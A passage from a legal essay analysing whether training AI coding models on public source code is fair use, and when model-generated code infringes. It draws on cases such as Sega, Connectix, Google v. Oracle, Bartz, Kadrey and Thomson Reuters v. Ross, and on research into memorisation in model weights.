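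The court also rejected the trial judge's suggested alternatives. Peeling open the chips would have produced only a diagram of the same object code. A clean room would have required a specification for programmers to work from without seeing the rival's program, and Accolade could get one only by disassembly. Accolade had copied entire programs, but the court gave this very little weight because its final use of them was so limited. Digital Law Online notes that the Federal Circuit had reached a similar conclusion about intermediate copying a month earlier in *Atari v. Nintendo*.

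### Connectix and the PlayStation

Connectix went further than Accolade. It sold Virtual Game Station, a program that let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. To build it, Connectix had to imitate both the PlayStation's hardware and its BIOS, the built-in software that runs the console. Its engineers bought a PlayStation, extracted the BIOS from a chip, and ran Sony's code on their own computers while they developed their imitation of the hardware. Each time they restarted a computer, it copied the BIOS into memory. When watching the code run did not explain a fault, they disassembled part of it.

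The trial judge in *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp* ruled for Sony, partly because Connectix had used the BIOS to develop its product instead of only studying it. In the Ninth Circuit's 2000 decision, Judge William Canby called that distinction artificial, since Accolade's engineers had also run and modified the code they were studying. Sony also argued that most of the copies were unnecessary, because Connectix could have disassembled the whole BIOS once and written its own before starting on the hardware. The court assumed for the sake of argument that this was possible, but held that the method of copying had to be necessary, not each copy. It observed that the engineers would have made far fewer copies if they had left their computers on. Sony did not claim that the finished product contained any of its code.

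An engineer, Aaron Giles, had downloaded one copy of the BIOS from the internet to test a disassembler he had written. The team stopped using that copy after discovering that it was the Japanese version. The court didn't decide whether the download infringed. It said that damages would be enough if it did, and that the download didn't justify stopping sales of a product it had hardly influenced.

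### Code that anyone can read

*Connectix* gives AI companies some support. A training run may load the same file many times and uses it to build a product, but neither fact would count against them under Canby's reasoning. However, the defence in these cases also depended on four facts about the defendants, and training on public source code matches some of those facts better than others.

**The copying must have been necessary.** This is the hardest condition for AI companies to meet. *Sega* protects disassembly only if the copier has no other way to reach the program's ideas and functions. A source file on GitHub needs no disassembly. Any programmer can read it, learn the method and write her own version, just as she could with the accounting textbook that the court contrasted with compiled code.

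The companies can reply that they want the patterns across millions of files, not the method in one file, and that nobody could read that many. Reading the 54 million repositories behind OpenAI's early model at a minute each, without a break, would take more than a century. This is true, but the necessity is different. Accolade had to copy because Sega's code was unreadable, whereas an AI company has to copy because it wants a machine to do the reading. If that were enough, anyone could make the same argument for scanning a large enough collection of textbooks. *Connectix* does not overcome this difference either, because the court there was comparing two ways of examining hidden code, and both required copying.

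Training that fails this condition may still be lawful. *Sega* describes one situation in which copying is fair as a matter of law, and outside it a court has to weigh the four statutory factors.

**The copier had a legitimate reason.** Accolade and Connectix wanted to make compatible products, and the court approved even though they competed with the copyright owners. Learning the methods used in programs in order to build a tool that writes programs looks legitimate too. The reason is weaker for learning from the comments and other expression in the files, because Accolade didn't need to learn how Sega's programmers phrased things to make its products compatible.

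**Nothing protected ended up in the product.** Connectix's program contained no Sony code, and the only Sega code in Accolade's games was the bytes that unlocked the console. The *Sega* court added that its ruling did not cover the finished games, so Sega could still sue over them. Coding models do not always meet this condition. GitHub's assistant Copilot has sometimes reproduced fragments of public code word for word. In a preprint on memorisation and open-source software, Emanuilov and Margoni describe some of these fragments as original and expressive, not just functional.

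**The copier had obtained the original lawfully.** Accolade and Connectix had bought what they took apart. Public repositories usually meet this condition too, because their owners offer the files for download, though often under licence terms. A company that collects stolen code someone else has posted is in a position closer to that of Giles, who downloaded a BIOS, and may have to pay for that copy even if the rest of its training is fair.

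### Copying that nobody reads

Matthew Sag and other copyright scholars have proposed a defence that doesn't depend on the code being hidden. They argue that copyright exists to control how an author's expression reaches an audience. Software that counts the words in a million novels has to copy every novel, but it doesn't show the text to anyone, so they call the copying a non-expressive use, which takes nothing that copyright was meant to protect. On this view, training is also a non-expressive use, provided that the model's output doesn't resemble the files it trained on. Some supporters treat non-expressive uses as fair use, and others think they fall outside the owner's rights altogether.

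The main objection is that a coding model learns from expression as well as methods. When the training software reaches line 34 of `split_bill`, it adjusts the weights to make "crumbs" slightly more probable after "The hungriest diners pick up the". It does the same for the `+=` in line 38. The procedure doesn't separate the protected words from the unprotected instructions. The words are also useful for training, because comments describe in English what the code beside them does, which helps a model answer requests in English.

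That does not settle the matter, because learning from expression is different from keeping it. Most of what a model picks up from millions of comments is convention, such as where to put them and how long they usually are, and copyright doesn't cover that. It also doesn't cover what the comment on line 34 tells a reader about the method. The objection is strongest where a model retains somebody's particular wording, or a developer trains it to do so. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey defended machine learning as fair use in 2020, but they thought the question should become "much tougher" when a system learns in order to copy expression, and gave the example of songs in the style of Ariana Grande.

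Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, argues that the theory of non-expressive use depends on an unclear word, "expression". If expression means the words and arrangement that make up a work, training plainly uses it. If it means only enough of them to infringe if they reappeared in a new work, training seldom uses it. But human authors who learn from books seldom use it either, and the law doesn't let them copy books for free. The remaining meaning is that a use is expressive only if somebody feels something in response to the work. Training would then be non-expressive, because a computer feels nothing. Brauneis thinks adopting this meaning would be bad policy, because copyright protects what people learn from works as well as the pleasure they take in them.

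His argument about feeling is especially strong for code, which programmers mostly read to learn something. If use without enjoyment were exempt from copyright, much ordinary reading of source code would be non-expressive too. His point that human authors usually pay, directly or indirectly, for what they learn from is weaker for code, since people who publish code on GitHub generally let others read it for free.

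### A dataset without comments

Could a company avoid the objection by removing the expression before training? Suppose Olga, who runs a small AI company, writes a tool that deletes every comment, replaces the names of local variables with numbered labels and gives every file the same spacing. The end of `split_bill` becomes:

```
    v11 = v7 - sum(v9.values())
    v12 = sorted(v1, key=v5.get, reverse=True)
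    for v2 in v12[:v11]:
        v9[v2] += 1
```

The tool keeps the names `split_bill`, `orders` and `tip_percent`, because other programs may use them when they call the function. It also keeps the word `"table"`, because the function looks for it in the data.

| Copy | Under Duan's test | Under the Federal Circuit's 2014 view |
|---|---|---|
| File as downloaded | Contains protected expression | Contains protected expression |
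| Stripped file | Little or nothing protected in a short function, perhaps more in a long file | Still contains protected structure, and perhaps protected names |
| Stripped file with routines sorted and phrasing standardised | Probably nothing protected, except text such as messages to the user | Most of the protected structure remains |

The differences between the rows follow from Duan's list of communicative elements. Olga's tool removes comments, spacing and the names of local variables, but leaves the order of the routines and the choice between equivalent ways of writing an instruction. A stricter tool could standardise both. It would have to leave text strings unchanged, which in an adventure game might include pages of dialogue that copyright covers like any other writing.

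The Federal Circuit treated creative choices about functional code as protected, so a court that followed it would find most of the author's choices still there. She decided how to divide the work into steps and who pays the leftover cents, and she had plenty of alternatives. Such a court would see Olga as similar to Karl, who sold a disguised copy of FrostWatch.

Olga infringes on the face of the statute under either view, because she has to download the original before she can strip it. Her defense depends on which view is right. If Duan is right, she resembles Accolade, which copied whole programs but kept only the parts that copyright doesn't protect. She could even argue that copying was necessary, since nobody can make a stripped file without first having the full one, although a judge might answer that she could have read the code instead. If the Federal Circuit is right, her first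 copy leads only to a second infringing copy, and stripping helps her little.

Removing the comments would also make her model worse. It would train on far less English beside the code, and would have to learn from other material what people mean when they ask it to split a bill. Copyright owners can use this against companies that leave the comments in. If the comments improve the model, a company will have trouble claiming that it has no use for the expression in the files. The company's best answer is that it values the information in the comments and not their wording, but the training software processes the wording.

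### Do the weights contain a copy?

Even if a court excuses the dataset, it matters whether the model's weights contain copied code. If they do, making the model was an act of copying, and so is every later download of it, even if nobody ever prompts the model for that code. That is a serious risk for companies that publish their weights. If the weights contain no copies, a copyright owner would have to sue over the dataset or particular outputs.

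Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, say that a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Learning to sort lists is not memorisation under this definition, but a model that can reproduce the 40 lines of `split_bill` has memorised the function, even if no user ever asks for it. They conclude that such a model is a "copy" of what it has memorised under copyright law, but take no position on whether the copy infringes. In an earlier paper with Katherine Lee, *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), they set out a broader theory under which a model is a copy of any work it can generate.

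The economist Tyler Cowen mocked this sort of reasoning by suggesting that newspapers sue the makers of toothpicks, since if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert its length into binary and then into English, you can find any article. OpenAI made a related point when it blamed manipulative prompts for the articles that the *New York Times* had got its model to reproduce. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model is not a neutral tool, because training has made it much more likely to produce some texts than others. Lemley and Cooper suggest asking how much the user has to put in. Microsoft Word can produce *Hamlet* only if somebody types *Hamlet*, and in the toothpick example all the information is in the instructions for measuring it. A model that continues a novel for pages after a short prompt must have got the text from somewhere other than the prompt.

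Other scholars deny that this makes the weights a copy. According to Lemley and Cooper, Adi Haviv and colleagues compare extracting text from a model to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the signals carry information about an image but a separate system has to produce the picture. Lemley and Cooper reply that there is no separate system here, because the model that stores the information also generates the text. Their reply seems right about where the text comes from, but it doesn't answer the legal question of how reliably a model must produce the text before its weights count as a copy.

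If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99.9%, it will produce the whole passage about 95% of the time. If it gives each one 90%, the chance falls to about one in 194. Lemley and Cooper found probabilities above 95% throughout *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when they gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the preceding 50 tokens. They regard even one success in 1,000 attempts as strong evidence of memorisation. But they expect American courts, which have not yet ruled on the point, to find a copy only where extracting the work is straightforward. Cooper's two papers therefore differ over cases in which a model has memorised a passage but seldom produces it.

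Their prediction has a weakness. Software that runs a model can be set to choose the most probable token every time instead of drawing one at random. With that setting, the passage that appeared once in 194 attempts would appear in every attempt, because each correct token was already the most probable. The weights would be the same under either setting, so it would be odd if they contained a copy under only one of them.

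Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the copyright cases, though he had no clients by July 2026. He and Cooper call their conclusion unsatisfying as policy, and the statute's text supports more than one answer. The Copyright Office is stricter and treats whatever the weights contain as a fixed copy. Courts in Munich and London have reached opposite results about different models.

With code, proving that a model can reproduce a passage is only the first step toward proving infringement. Thousands of programmers write the same imports and loops, so a model may produce them without having memorised any particular file, and they would be free to copy anyway. Repetition in the training data also makes memorisation more likely, and popular functions appear in many repositories. The owner of `split_bill` would therefore do best to test the model on her oddest lines. If it produces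 her wording about the hungriest diners and their crumbs after seeing only the code above it, it has almost certainly memorised that wording. If it produces only the rule for the spare cents, in other words and with other names, it has reproduced her method, which is allowed under *Baker*.

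## Does the functional nature of code make training on it fair use?

Section 102(b) does not excuse the copies in a training set, and an AI company can hardly argue, as Accolade did, that copying was the only way to read the code. That leaves the general fair use test, in which a judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the owner's market. The company must prove fair use, because it is a defence. The functional nature of code bears most directly on the nature of the work, but it can also affect the other three factors. It affected all four in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the only case in which the Supreme Court has applied the test to a computer program.

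### The Supreme Court on Java's declarations

In 2016 a jury found that Google's copying of Java's declarations was fair use, but the Federal Circuit overturned the verdict in 2018. The Supreme Court then ruled for Google by six votes to two, more than ten years after the case began. It counted about 11,500 copied lines, while the Federal Circuit had counted 7,000 in 2014. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion began with the nature of the copyrighted work.

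Breyer wrote that programs, unlike novels and films, "almost always serve functional purposes", and that this makes traditional copyright concepts hard to apply to them. He then distinguished two kinds of code. Implementing code, such as the lines inside `max` that compare the two numbers, takes creativity because its author has to balance speed against memory use. Declaring code, such as the line that names `max` and its inputs, is inseparable from the division of computing tasks into packages and classes, an idea that copyright doesn't cover. It also gets much of its value from programmers who don't own it but have put effort into learning it. He concluded that declaring code, if copyright covers it at all, is further from the core of copyright than most programs, such as implementing code.

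When courts consider the purpose of a use, they usually ask whether it is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character and does not just replace the original. Google had copied the declarations for the same reason Sun wrote them, so that programmers could call subroutines by name. Breyer thought a court could not stop there, because almost anyone who copies part of a program wants it to do the same job, and fair use would then hardly ever apply to software. He looked instead at what Google had built, a new smartphone platform where programmers could use skills they already had.

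The 11,500 lines were 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in Java's API. Breyer thought Google had copied them because programmers knew them, not for their creativity or beauty. He considered the amount reasonable because Google needed it for a legitimate, transformative purpose.

On market effects, he relied on evidence that Sun was badly placed to succeed in smartphones whatever Google did. He also thought that much of Android's profit came from the effort programmers had put into learning Java, and that letting Oracle enforce its copyright would turn the declarations into "a lock limiting the future creativity of new programs". Justice Thomas, dissenting, pointed to evidence of losses. Amazon had used the free availability of Android to negotiate a 97.5% discount on its Java licence, and Samsung's contract with Oracle had fallen from $40 million to about $1 million.

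### Ordinary code

Breyer's ruling helps AI companies less than a summary of it might suggest, because the files in a training set are mostly implementing code and comments. His two special reasons for treating declarations leniently don't apply to these. Programmers haven't spent years learning to call `split_bill`, and its author couldn't use copyright in its 40 lines to lock anyone out of a platform. Breyer also described implementing code as creative.

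The general reasoning in *Google v. Oracle* does help the fair use argument. Breyer treated a program's functional purpose as relevant to fair use for every kind of code, and he wrote that judges can use the doctrine to separate "expressive and functional features of computer code where those features are mixed". This suggests that novels are nearest the core of copyright, implementing code is further out and declarations are furthest. Thomas, dissenting, argued that declarations are nearer the core than implementing code because programmers read declarations and never see the code behind them. His argument is also awkward for companies that train on public source code, where programmers can read both.

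In *Apple v. Corellium* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit applied the ruling to a whole operating system. Corellium had copied Apple's iOS to make software that ran virtual iPhones for security researchers, and the court held that the copying was fair, partly because an operating system is functional. But the opinion was unpublished, so it doesn't bind later panels of the court. The case is also closer to *Sega* than to AI training, because the researchers were studying the program that Corellium had copied, while the purpose of training isn't to examine any particular file.

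### Two judges on training with books

Two judges in the same federal court in San Francisco issued the first rulings on generative AI, two days apart in June 2025. Both cases were about books, and both judges discussed what copyright does not protect.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had bought some books in print and scanned them, and had downloaded more than seven million others from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup, who had presided over the Java trials, held that training on the books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup said they would have had a different case if it had.

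The plaintiffs argued that Anthropic had trained on the creative parts of their books, not only on the parts that anyone may use. Alsup answered that the model had learned grammar, composition and style from thousands of works. Citing section 102(b), he reasoned that a person who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not infringe. He also rejected the plaintiffs' argument about competition, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well will lead to competing books.

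The judge in Bartz v. Anthropic did not excuse the pirated copies that the company kept in a permanent library. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, before any appeals court had reviewed his ruling.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where thirteen authors had sued over the training of its Llama models, but he thought most companies in Meta's position should lose. He agreed that the training was highly transformative, and the evidence showed that nobody could get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Unlike Alsup, he thought a model that can produce endless new works may dilute the market for the books it trained on, even if no single output infringes, and that this will often defeat fair use. Meta won because the plaintiffs had hardly raised this argument and offered no useful evidence for it.

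Meta also argued that it used the books only for their functional elements, such as statistics about which words follow which. Chhabria rejected this because word order, word choice and syntax are how people express ideas.

That answer works less well for code. In `split_bill`, the author chose the wording of the comments and names like `crumbs`. But the brackets follow Python's rules, and most of the order follows the method, because nobody can share out the spare cents before working out how many there are. Much of what a model learns from the order of tokens in a program is therefore not expression, especially on Duan's reading of section 102(b). Alsup's argument applies more easily to code, because if a model may absorb an author's style, it may also absorb a programmer's way of indexing a list.

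### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit issued the first appeals ruling on AI training. It ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up founded to let lawyers ask a database questions in plain English, and in favour of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw.

Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which briefly state each point of law in a judge's opinion. American judges' opinions have no copyright, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains that Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 memos to train its software to learn which passages answer which questions. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant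 answers. LegalEase's writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions.

Suppose, for example, that a judge writes, "The defendant had known since spring that the stair was rotten, and he must answer for the fall of his tenant's guest." A Westlaw editor turns this into the headnote "A landlord is liable for injury to a tenant's guest caused by a known defect in a stairway." The memo's question is then "Is a landlord liable for injury to a tenant's guest caused by a known defect in a stairway?", with the judge's sentence as the "great" answer. The finished search tool would show a lawyer the judge's sentence but never the headnote, and it would generate no text of its own.

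Ross advertised its service as a replacement for Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

#### Originality and merger

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left most of the case to a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of the 2,830 headnotes he had compared with the memos and the opinions (Bibas, 2025). He found infringement only where the memo question was so close to the headnote, and so far from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

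He compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes an original work by choosing what to cut from a block of marble that nobody owns. The Third Circuit also found the headnotes original. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the editors had to choose the legal issue, decide how much background to include, and describe the point accurately and briefly. These choices were enough to meet *Feist*'s requirement of a "creative spark".

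Merger was a more serious objection, because a headnote must state a point of law accurately and there may be few good ways to do that. *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), a brief from outsiders to the case, argues that merger prevents copyright in individual headnotes. Westlaw's guidelines give this argument some support, since editors should generally follow the court's language, keep to 800 characters where possible and include only essential facts. Bibas rejected the defence, reasoning that a point of law can be put in many ways, and the Third Circuit upheld his judgment. Authors Alliance, a group that supports authors who want their work to circulate widely, published a response by Dave Hansen arguing that the judges had got merger wrong and done fair use a disservice.

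The judges seem to have had the better argument on these particular headnotes. Bibas chose the ones whose wording differed from the opinion's, so each point of law had at least two expressions, the judge's and the editor's. But two is not many, and under *Lexmark* the options that count are those that exist in practice. A headnote that followed the opinion almost word for word would support a much weaker claim, yet under Bibas's sculptor comparison it seems to be protected too.

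The point matters for code because a comment describes a method much as a headnote describes a judge's ruling. Anyone may use the method or quote the ruling, and the comment or headnote is a short, accurate sentence that somebody wrote about it. If the headnote about the stairway is original, the comment "The tip follows the appetite. Round every share down" has a good claim to be original too. Headnotes gave LegalEase an easy way to frame a question in English, and comments are useful in training for much the same reason.

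#### Fair use

Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She accepted that using headnotes to train software differed from showing them to lawyers, but only slightly, because Ross trained the software to run a legal research service like Westlaw. Its use was "minimally transformative at best". According to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), a set of case summaries, the court also relied on the highly commercial nature of the use, the substantial copying, and harm to the value of the headnotes and to potential markets for them. Thomson Reuters had itself used the headnotes to train an AI search function.

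The reference to substantial copying departs from the trial court's ruling, in which Bibas counted the amount copied in Ross's favor because users of its tool never saw a headnote. Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reports that Ross told the appeals court its use of the headnotes had "radically promoted scientific progress" and increased access to justice. The court still found the use unfair, so public benefits of this kind may not protect a company whose purpose is so close to the owner's.

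Sag, whose theory of non-expressive use would cover a tool like this, disagreed with the trial ruling. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) called the finding on the purpose of the use puzzling, because Bibas had acknowledged that the tool did not reproduce the headnotes. The objection is strong if one judges training only by its output, but the Third Circuit judged it by the business it served.

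Ross had two further arguments on appeal. One relied on the Third Circuit's April 2026 ruling in *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes*. UpCodes is a website that publishes building codes, which incorporate technical standards by reference. The Society, which wrote some of those standards, had sued to stop UpCodes from posting them, and the court held that the posting was likely to be fair use. The court then asked both parties in the Ross case how the ruling affected their dispute. Xira's *Each Side Claims the Same Recent Ruling Supports Its Position* (2026) recounts that each claimed the ruling for its own side. In June, Ross's lawyer told the Third Circuit (2026) that *UpCodes* required it to rule for Ross at once.

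The cases were easy to distinguish. Builders have to obey a standard once a government has written it into a building code, so publishing the standard tells them what the law is. Headnotes are not binding, and Ross already had about ten million judges' opinions that it could use freely. Technical standards resemble code in that both set out how to do things, but *UpCodes* is of little help to coding companies because hardly any source code has the force of law.

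Ross also cited a 2026 statement on AI by the US Department of Justice. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support fair use, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The department's view does not bind the judges.

### Does Ross reach coding models?

Lawyers already disagree about how far the ruling extends. Kevin Madigan (2026) gives the copyright owners' view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the court stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other AI lawsuits to test the court's reasoning almost immediately.

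Ross relied on *Sega*, *Connectix* and *Google v. Oracle*, in which the defendants copied in the course of making something new. Bibas ruled that those cases did not help Ross, for two reasons. They were all about computer code, which is functional in a way that headnotes are not. And in those cases competitors had to copy the code to reach the ideas inside it, whereas Ross could have written its own questions.

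An AI company that trains on programs can use the first reason, the functional nature of software, because it has copied code. The second, that the software was hidden, counts against the company when the code was readable all along. A judge who took both reasons seriously would have to decide which one the earlier rulings depended on. *Google v. Oracle* suggests that hidden code is not the only kind that can be copied fairly, because Java's declarations were public and Google's copying was still fair. But nothing else would have worked for Google either, because programmers already knew those names.

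The US Copyright Office took a middle position in its report on generative AI training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. It wrote that copying factual or functional works, such as computer code, is more likely to be fair than copying novels, films, art or music. But it rejected the claim that training is non-expressive, arguing that language models absorb how authors select and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which is the essence of expression in language. That argument is harder to make for programs under section 102(b), because the selection and arrangement of instructions is largely what makes a program work. The Office did not resolve this problem. Its report isn't binding on courts, though judges may find it persuasive.

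### The four factors applied to a coding model

No American court appears to have decided whether training on source code is fair use, so this section is a prediction. The best-known lawsuit over a coding model, which programmers brought in 2022 against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, does not raise the question because the programmers did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement. A company that trains a general coding model on lawfully obtained public code, and keeps the model from reproducing long passages, probably has a better defence than Anthropic or Meta had for books. Most of that advantage comes from how code's functional nature affects the market factor, rather than from the factor under which lawyers usually discuss function.

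**The nature of the work** favours the company, though not strongly. Its best argument is that source files exist to make computers do things, and that copyright covers only a small part of most of them. The owner can reply that implementing code is creative, as Breyer said, and that comments are ordinary prose. A judge could reasonably count this factor for the company and still rule against it. In the AI training cases, the factor has favoured the losing side every time. Alsup and Chhabria counted it for the authors, because books are expressive, but ruled for the AI companies. Bibas ruled against Ross even though he counted the factor in its favour, having found the headnotes "not that creative", as the law firm Finnegan reports.

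**The purpose of the copying** depends on what the file was for. `split_bill` divides a bill, while the model writes programs, so the purposes differ about as much as they did in the book cases. The owner's best argument is that programmers also read code to learn how something is done, and a coding model now gives them the answer instead. This fairly describes tutorials and worked examples.

A closer match to Ross would be a company that sells programming exercises with model solutions. Suppose an AI company asks to license 25,000 of them, is refused, and hires contractors to reword the questions and rank four or five solutions to each. It then trains its model on the results and advertises it as a cheaper way to learn programming. This is nearly what Ross did, and the AI company would probably lose even though the solutions are code, because a judge would see that it had used a competitor's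 material to build a business serving the same customers.

**The amount copied** is the whole of every file, which at first looks like the owner's strongest fact. AI developers can't argue, as Google did, that they copied only 0.4%. But Judges Alsup and Chhabria both accepted the copying of entire books because the training needed them, and that reason is at least as good for programs. Line 38 of `split_bill` adds a cent to `owed[diner]`, which makes no sense without line 29, which creates `owed`, and line 30, which starts filling it. A model trained only on scattered lines would learn very little about how programs fit together.

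The owner can answer that the model did not need *her* file, which is true of any one file among millions. But if that argument worked, it would work for every owner, and the company could train on nothing. Her better argument is that a company that wants only the methods could strip out the comments, as Olga did, so it copies more than it needs by keeping them. The company can reply that its model would be worse without them.

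**The effect on the market** is likely to decide whether training on code is fair use, and it is where the functional nature of code matters most. Suppose Tomas sells a billing component to restaurant software companies for $200 a year and publishes its source so that customers can check it. A model trains on it along with other code. A year later, many of his customers ask the model for a billing component instead of buying his. The model writes one that contains none of Tomas's text, and he loses half his sales.

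Under Chhabria's theory, Tomas has the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. The new components compete with his, and the model can write them quickly and cheaply partly because the company copied his file. A jury could understand this harm, and dilution may be easier to prove for software than for novels, because a restaurant needs only one billing component, while readers who finish one thriller often buy another.

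But Tomas's customers were paying for a component that adds up bills correctly, and copyright has never given him control over that function. Baker's forms also cost less than Selden's and took Selden's customers, and the Supreme Court let Baker sell them because Selden's rights did not extend to the system. If the law counts customers lost to an independently written program as copyright harm, the market factor gives Tomas the control over his method that section 102(b) denies him. *Google v. Oracle* also supports the company, since Breyer weighed the public's interest in new programs against Oracle's losses.

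This seems the strongest argument that function makes training on code fair. It is stronger than the parallel argument for novels, because someone who buys a thriller is buying the expression. But Baker's business did not depend on reproducing Selden's essay, even if he copied Selden's system, whereas the AI company reproduced every word of Tomas's file to build its model. Chhabria would say the harm came from that copying, whatever the output looked like. A judge who agreed would still have to decide how much of Tomas's loss came from the expression in the file. It may be very little, since the company could have trained on other people's billing programs.

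Market harm can also include lost licence fees. Courts are cautious about counting them because the argument is circular. Every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee she might have charged, so if that always counted, no use would be fair. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for training, but Bibas counted them. According to Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor Is Not Fair*, he recognised a potential market for AI training data because Ross had not shown that there was none. That puts the burden of proof on the company, as fair use law formally does, whereas Chhabria ruled against the authors for lack of evidence.

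There is some evidence of a market for code. In 2024 Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, agreed to supply its content to Google and to OpenAI. Owners of large private collections could make similar deals. It is much harder to imagine a company negotiating with the developers of 54 million repositories, many of whom already let people use their work for free. A court might therefore find a licensing market for Stack Overflow's answers but not for `split_bill`.

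Where the owner sues will matter until the Supreme Court or more appeals courts rule. The Third Circuit covers Delaware, where many large AI companies are incorporated, so an owner can often sue there and rely on *Ross*. The company would probably ask the judge to move the case to California.

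## When does code written by a model infringe?

A ruling that training a model was fair use does not cover the code the model writes. If that code matches someone's file, a court compares the two as it would if a programmer had written the copy. The file's copyright owner must prove that the code came from the file and that it copies the owner's expression. The owner might sue the company that runs the model or the user who put the code in a product. A user who didn't know where the code came from can still infringe, although not knowing may reduce the damages.

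### How an owner proves that a model copied

Copyright owners seldom have direct evidence of copying, so courts let them prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities suggest copying. An owner who can't show access needs a similarity so striking that it rules out independent creation. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the things courts look for, including how intricate the shared passage is and whether both works contain the same mistakes.

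Access is usually easy to show for code on GitHub. The owner can point out that her file was public before the developers collected their training data, and GitHub has described Copilot as trained on billions of lines of public code. Most companies keep their datasets secret, so she may need a court order to find out whether they include her file. A coding agent, which is a model that can also run commands and open files, may also gain access by fetching the code while it works. Its log may show which file it read and when.

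Someone who writes the same thing as another author without having seen her work doesn't infringe her copyright, but someone who saw the work and forgot it can. In 1976 a federal judge in New York held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", although he thought Harrison had copied the tune subconsciously. A model trained on a file is closer to Harrison's position than to that of someone who never saw the work. But a model doesn't necessarily draw on a file it was trained on, and many functions are so ordinary that it would have written the same lines without that file.

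Researchers can test whether a model reproduces a function because it trained on it. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the same model, only one of which had trained on a particular set of functions. They counted a function as memorised only if the version trained on it reproduced it and the other did not. In one test, the open model OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word after training on them. The earlier version had already completed 1.2% that way, and only 0.5% of the functions counted as memorised. So about two thirds of the matches would probably have appeared anyway, either because the code was predictable or because the earlier version had trained on something nearly identical.

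An AI company could offer an experiment like this as evidence of independent creation, but the evidence would have two weaknesses. First, training a second large model without one owner's file costs too much, so researchers use an earlier version of the model instead, and nobody can be sure that it never saw the code. Second, a court considers what the model actually did. If it copied one author's file, it is no defence that it would otherwise have copied another's. The experiment will help most with short, standard code, which is often free to copy in any case.

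### The two versions of isEven

The complaint in the Copilot lawsuit, which Duan analyses, contains an example in which the evidence of copying is good and the case for infringement is very poor. Copilot produced a JavaScript function that tests whether a number is even, and the programmers who sued set it beside one from Marijn Haverbeke's textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*. Both functions begin with `function isEven(n) {` and then go through the same four steps, each starting on a new line. The sign ↵ marks a further line break within a step:

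| Step | Copilot | Textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Zero is even | `if (n == 0)` ↵ `return true;` | `if (n == 0) return true;` |
| One is odd | `else if (n == 1)` ↵ `return false;` | `else if (n == 1) return false;` |
| Drop any minus sign and start again | `else if (n < 0)` ↵ `return isEven(-n);` | `else if (n < 0) return isEven(-n);` |
| Otherwise subtract two and start again | `else` ↵ `return isEven(n - 2);` | `else return isEven(n - 2);` |

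Both versions subtract two repeatedly until they reach 0 or 1. Given 7, the function calls itself with 5, then 3, then 1, which shows that 7 is odd. Given a negative number, it first drops the minus sign. This is roundabout, since a remainder test would take one short line. Haverbeke's version is the book's answer to an exercise on recursion, in which a function calls itself.

The plaintiffs argued that the two versions were the same except for line breaks, which mean nothing in JavaScript. They have a good argument that the code was copied. Few people who only needed to know whether a number was even would write this, and both versions have the same flaw. Given 0.5, they cycle through −1.5, 1.5, −0.5 and back to 0.5, and never return an answer. Still, the source may not have been Haverbeke's own text, because many of his readers have probably posted nearly identical answers to the exercise.

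In analyzing infringement, Duan first filters out the method. This includes the three conditions and their order, the values the function returns, and the subtraction of two, because all of these affect what the computer does. Duan also filters out the name `isEven`, because other programs use it to call the function. The three remaining similarities are the variable name `n`, the missing braces around the return statements, and the placement of each `if` or `else` on a new line.

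Duan leaves open whether these add up to protected expression. That seems very unlikely, because programmers call almost any whole number `n` and the other two choices are common layout habits. The versions differ in their line breaks, which the plaintiffs dismissed but which are among the few things in the function that express anything to a reader. Haverbeke kept each condition and its result together on one line, which is compact. Copilot's version puts each result on its own line, where it is easier to notice.

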